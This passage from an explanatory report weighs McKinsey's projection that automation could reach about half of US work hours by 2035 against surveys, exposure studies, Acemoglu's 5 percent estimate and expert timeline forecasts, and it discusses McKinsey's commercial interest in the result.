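Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 percent saw no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. But most of these businesses weren't using AI. If only AI users reported a change, about a quarter of them did so, split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

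*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. On average, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. If McKinsey's projected 21 percent fall in labor demand by 2035 were spread evenly, it would come to about six percent in three years. The comparison is loose because the executives' figure includes any hiring that AI makes possible, and because on an S-curve most of the change would come later.

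Early effects may appear in hiring before layoffs. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They also said the most valuable uses often required reorganizing roles and workplaces. That takes longer than buying software, which helps explain why use has spread faster than savings.

### Exposure to language models

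Some other researchers' estimates of how much work AI could affect look similar to McKinsey's. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock (2023) assessed which O*NET tasks a person could finish in half the time or less, without lowering quality, by using a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude). They found that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected. About 15 percent of all tasks qualified with the model alone, and between 47 and 56 percent qualified with further software built around it.

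The upper figure, 56 percent, almost matches McKinsey's 57 percent for technical automation potential, but a person still performs an exposed task, only faster. If all tasks took equal time and every exposed task took exactly half as long as before, 56 percent exposure would free 28 percent of work hours. McKinsey's comparable figure is the 44 percent of hours that agents could perform, since Eloundou and colleagues did not consider robots. Most of the difference between 28 and 44 percent comes from McKinsey's all-or-nothing scoring rule.

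Anthropic found that 97 percent of the observed use of Claude was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible, so later usage fits their exposure scores fairly well in that respect. But the scores are much less useful for predicting who will adopt the technology. Bick and colleagues found that exposure explained only some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks. The scores also date from early 2023, before models could carry out long tasks on a computer, so new scores would probably be higher.

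### Is automation worth the cost?

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied computer vision, which is software that interprets images. For each task, they compared the cost of building and running a system with the wages it would save. At the prices of the time, automation would have been cost-effective for tasks that accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks.

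Svanberg and colleagues gave the example of a small bakery. Bakers spend about 6 percent of their work checking ingredients by eye. In a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year, a camera system could save about $14,000 a year in wages, much less than it would cost to develop and maintain. A large chain could spread the development cost over hundreds of kitchens. The researchers estimated that even if costs fell by 20 percent a year, it would be decades before most vision tasks were worth automating within individual firms.

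McKinsey uses its wage test to answer the same question, but its result is much more favorable for cheap software. The results differ largely because of who pays for development. In the computer-vision study, most firms had to pay for a system fitted to their own task. With a general language model, the developer spreads that cost over millions of customers, so the 23 percent is probably too low for office work in 2026. It may still be a good guide to robots, which account for a good part of the hours in the 2035 figure.

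### Acemoglu's 5 percent

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used both of these studies in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper that the journal Economic Policy published in 2025. Acemoglu started from the exposure scores and put about 20 percent of US labor tasks, weighted by their economic value, within reach of AI. He then applied the 23 percent from computer vision to all of them:

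0.20 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046,

so employers could profitably automate or assist a little under 5 percent of tasks within ten years.

The next table compares his assumptions with one combination that would produce McKinsey's figure. McKinsey hasn't published the two inputs in its column.

| | Acemoglu, ten years from 2024 | One way to reach McKinsey's figure for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work within reach of machines | about 20% | 79% |
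| Share of that work where employers use them | 23% | 70% |
| Result | 4.6% | 55% |

McKinsey's result is about twelve times as large as Acemoglu's. The first row accounts for a factor of four, partly because McKinsey includes robots and all other software and partly because it assumes machines will keep improving. The second row accounts for a factor of three, because McKinsey assumes nearly every delay eventually ends, while Acemoglu counts only automation that is profitable within the decade.

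Acemoglu wrote the paper partly in response to much larger forecasts from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. It is the most prominent criticism of this line of research, though it predates McKinsey's 2035 estimate. He concluded that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replied that other studies support higher values for his inputs. Using those values in Acemoglu's framework, they found a median gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

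The 2026 surveys also suggest that Acemoglu's inputs were too low. He assumed AI would save about 27 percent of labor costs on the tasks it affected. Multiplying that by the 4.6 percent share of tasks affected gives a saving of about 1.2 percent of all labor costs after ten years. Workers were already reporting savings of 2.2 percent of their hours in 2026. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent in three years, twice what Acemoglu expected in ten. But most of them had seen no gain yet, and saving an hour doesn't raise productivity if the worker spends it on something of little value. Measured use is therefore ahead of the low estimate but behind the path to the high one.

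### If AI overtakes experts before 2028

Some forecasters think McKinsey's estimate is too cautious. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. The update gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The update's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab.

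In McKinsey's model, AI this capable would raise every cognitive and social rating to the top level within about a year. In an extreme case, machines able to do all remaining work, including physical work, would go on sale in 2028, and employers would adopt them along the same two curves as in the reconstruction. By 2035, automation would reach 93 percent of hours in the early scenario and 24 percent in the late one. The midpoint is between 58 and 59 percent, only about five points above the reconstruction's 53 percent.

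The result hardly changes because half of the average comes from the slow curve, on which employers use only 13 percent of a new technology's potential after seven years. A forecast like the AI Futures Project's therefore conflicts with McKinsey's adoption curve more than with its ratings of what machines can do. AI that outperforms experts could connect software to company records, redesign workflows and train staff, tasks that slowed the spread of past technologies. Licensing laws, customers' preferences and the supply of computing power and robots would still cause delays. Nobody has data on how quickly employers adopt a technology that can do most of its own installation.

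McKinsey's job figures depend on people filling much of the freed time with new tasks. If machines were better than people at those tasks too, employers would have less reason to assign them to people. That would undermine the conversion from hours to jobs more than the hours figure itself.

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, shows a similar break. In scenarios where growth stays below about twice its normal rate, unemployment remains within its historical range. When growth is faster than any in economic history, wages and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers. Visitors can enter their own assumptions about capability and adoption and see the results.

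### A slower panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, assuming AI reaches that level this century.

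These dates don't rule out automating half of work hours by 2035, because the milestone is much harder than anything McKinsey's model requires. AI that could do most office work would still miss the milestone if a few kinds of therapist or negotiator remained better than it. By McKinsey's ratings, agents could already do about two-thirds of nonphysical work hours in 2024.

Under a slow forecast, the estimate is lower mainly because machines improve less before 2030. The midpoint in the reconstruction is 41 percent with no improvement, so modest progress would put it in the 40s. Automating the last nonphysical activities would take far longer. If machines mastered them in 2050, the adoption times McKinsey used in 2017 would put 90 percent adoption between about 2058 and 2078.

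Timing may explain part of the gap, because the panel answered about six months before the AI Futures Project's update, during a period of rapid progress. But six months probably doesn't explain most of a two-decade difference. The forecasters disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research, a possibility that McKinsey's adoption model does not treat as a separate input.

### McKinsey's commercial interest

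McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and an estimate that combines large potential with slow, difficult adoption suits that business. It gives executives reason to think that a great deal is at stake and that they will need help. The McKinsey Global Institute's web page for the 2025 research also advertised an event at which two McKinsey partners would discuss "the hidden value pools leaders are missing" in physical AI.

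The institute says that the firm's partners fund its research and that no outside business or government commissions it. This rules out a client paying for a particular result, but the partners may still have an interest in the result. Other sources in the debate have interests too. Eloundou and Mishkin worked at OpenAI, Anthropic sells the product whose use it measures, and Benaich invests in AI companies.

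McKinsey's published method partly addresses the concern. It uses public employment data, so others could detect an inflated count of billing clerks, for example. McKinsey also lowered its headline figure in 2025 by leading with the cautious estimate of technical potential.

The least reassuring part of the method is how the researchers combine the fast and slow scenarios, because they have the most discretion there. Even if they report every expert's opinion honestly, this choice alone moves the result in the reconstruction between "more than half" and about two-fifths. McKinsey could address this by publishing the share of hours that its base estimate implies for each year from 2026, so that anyone could compare those figures with new survey results.

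Published criticism of the September report has so far focused more on jobs than on hours. Gioino interviewed the urbanist Richard Florida, who had no part in the research and mostly agreed with its optimism. Florida compared the coming changes with the decline of farming and manufacturing employment, and expected many displaced service workers to find better-paid work in fitness and other wellness businesses. McKinsey's own results are less encouraging, since only one displaced worker in seven has a direct path to a growing job that needs little retraining and pays at least as much, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential.
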